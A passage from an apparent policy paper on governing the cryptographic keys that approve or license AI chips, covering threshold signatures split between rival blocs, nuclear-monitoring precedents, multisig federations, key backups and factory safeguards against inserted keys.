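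Requiring two of three signatures from each bloc removes the neutral party from the decision. This would take only a small change to the device's program, which would keep two lists of custodians and count the signatures from each separately. One custodian on each side could die, lose a key or refuse to sign without stopping the work. Bloc A would have to recruit two of bloc B's custodians to get approval without bloc B's consent. The three keys therefore protect each government against one disloyal employee, but they don't protect either bloc against the other's government.

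This rule looks best for new restrictions between two rivals, but it makes deadlock more likely. Either government can block an update for as long as it likes, and missing keys block updates more often than under a 5-of-7 rule. The extension rule does not solve the problem, because a majority of two blocs means both must agree, so either could let all the chips stop by refusing to extend the old rules. Letting one bloc extend them alone would avoid this, but that bloc could then do so secretly.

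The neutral party's role could be limited to co-signing one-month extensions of the current rules at either bloc's request, while new rules would still need both blocs' agreement. A corrupt neutral could then help one side prolong the old rules by a few weeks, but could not help it write new ones. The parties would have to limit repeated extensions and have a replacement ready in case the neutral was absent when the rules were about to expire.

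### Signed data in nuclear monitoring

Two international organisations already depend on signed data from countries that might want to alter it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization collects readings from stations that monitor for nuclear explosions, many of them run by institutions in the host country. The IAEA uses similar methods to authenticate images from cameras it leaves in nuclear plants.

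Member states can get the nuclear test-ban organisation's (CTBTO's) monitoring data and analyse it themselves, so an official there would find it hard to suppress a suspicious reading. The IAEA's pictures from inside nuclear plants are confidential, so other countries have to rely much more on its staff. Evidence from AI data centres would probably be at least as secret, so AI verification is more likely to share the IAEA's problem of depending on a few officials.

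In both systems, a stolen key could help someone forge evidence but could not turn off a reactor. The systems are therefore good precedents for attestation keys, but of little use for keys that license or disable chips.

### Keys that no person can use alone

A device that guards an approval key can prevent some kinds of misuse by its custodian. Strong Federations, the cryptocurrency design, relies on such devices. In Liquid, the first network built on it, 8 of 11 members must approve a transaction. Each member's signing key stays in a separate hardened device, and signing is automatic when certain conditions are met. By the formulas above, four members could block approval, and two conflicting records could both be approved only if at least five members signed both.

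Dilley and colleagues have the devices delete their keys if they detect an attack. Enough deletions would freeze the network, which the designers prefer to letting a thief empty it. But such hardware traditionally treats sudden heating or a long loss of internet access as a sign of attack. A technician could therefore destroy a key by interfering with the cooling, and a power cut might do the same by accident. If the devices sign AI licences, losing their keys could stop chips across a whole country.

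In Strong Federations, nobody can recover the keys that sign the network's records, because the members could agree to start again with new ones. The keys that release bitcoin have a recovery process, because losing too many would lose the money for good. If the chips cannot accept a replacement key, an AI approval key is more like the bitcoin keys, so it needs a backup, and somebody has to look after that backup.

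Backups conflict with the serial-number remedy because two devices with the same key would each keep their own record. A government could approve version 8 with the main device and secretly extend version 7 with the spare. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an approver has *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. The parties could seal the spare in a vault with guards from both sides, but they would then depend on those guards. A witnessed key ceremony could help establish how many copies existed at the start.

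Each state would also have to trust a signing device in its rival's territory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that guarantee processors in general could be installed in pairs, one supplied by each bloc, with the equipment locking if their outputs differ. A hidden function in one processor would then not be enough to defeat the safeguard. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, or a series of enclosures made by different sides.

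Some of the people who could defeat the scheme work in the factory. The approvers' public keys are loaded into each AI chip's guarantee processor during assembly, and a technician who added an extra key to the list would give someone an extra vote. Aarne and Petrie propose having a representative of each major bloc on site at all times and testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The chance that the sample would include at least one altered device is about 63% if the factory had altered 1,000 devices, and about 10% if it had altered 100.

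The people who write and review the signing device's software must also be trusted. If nobody can change that software, any flaw in it is permanent. If the custodians can update it, they could remove the rule against signing twice, so updates should need consent from both blocs. Like any HSM, the device would still sign a harmful version if enough authorised people submitted it.
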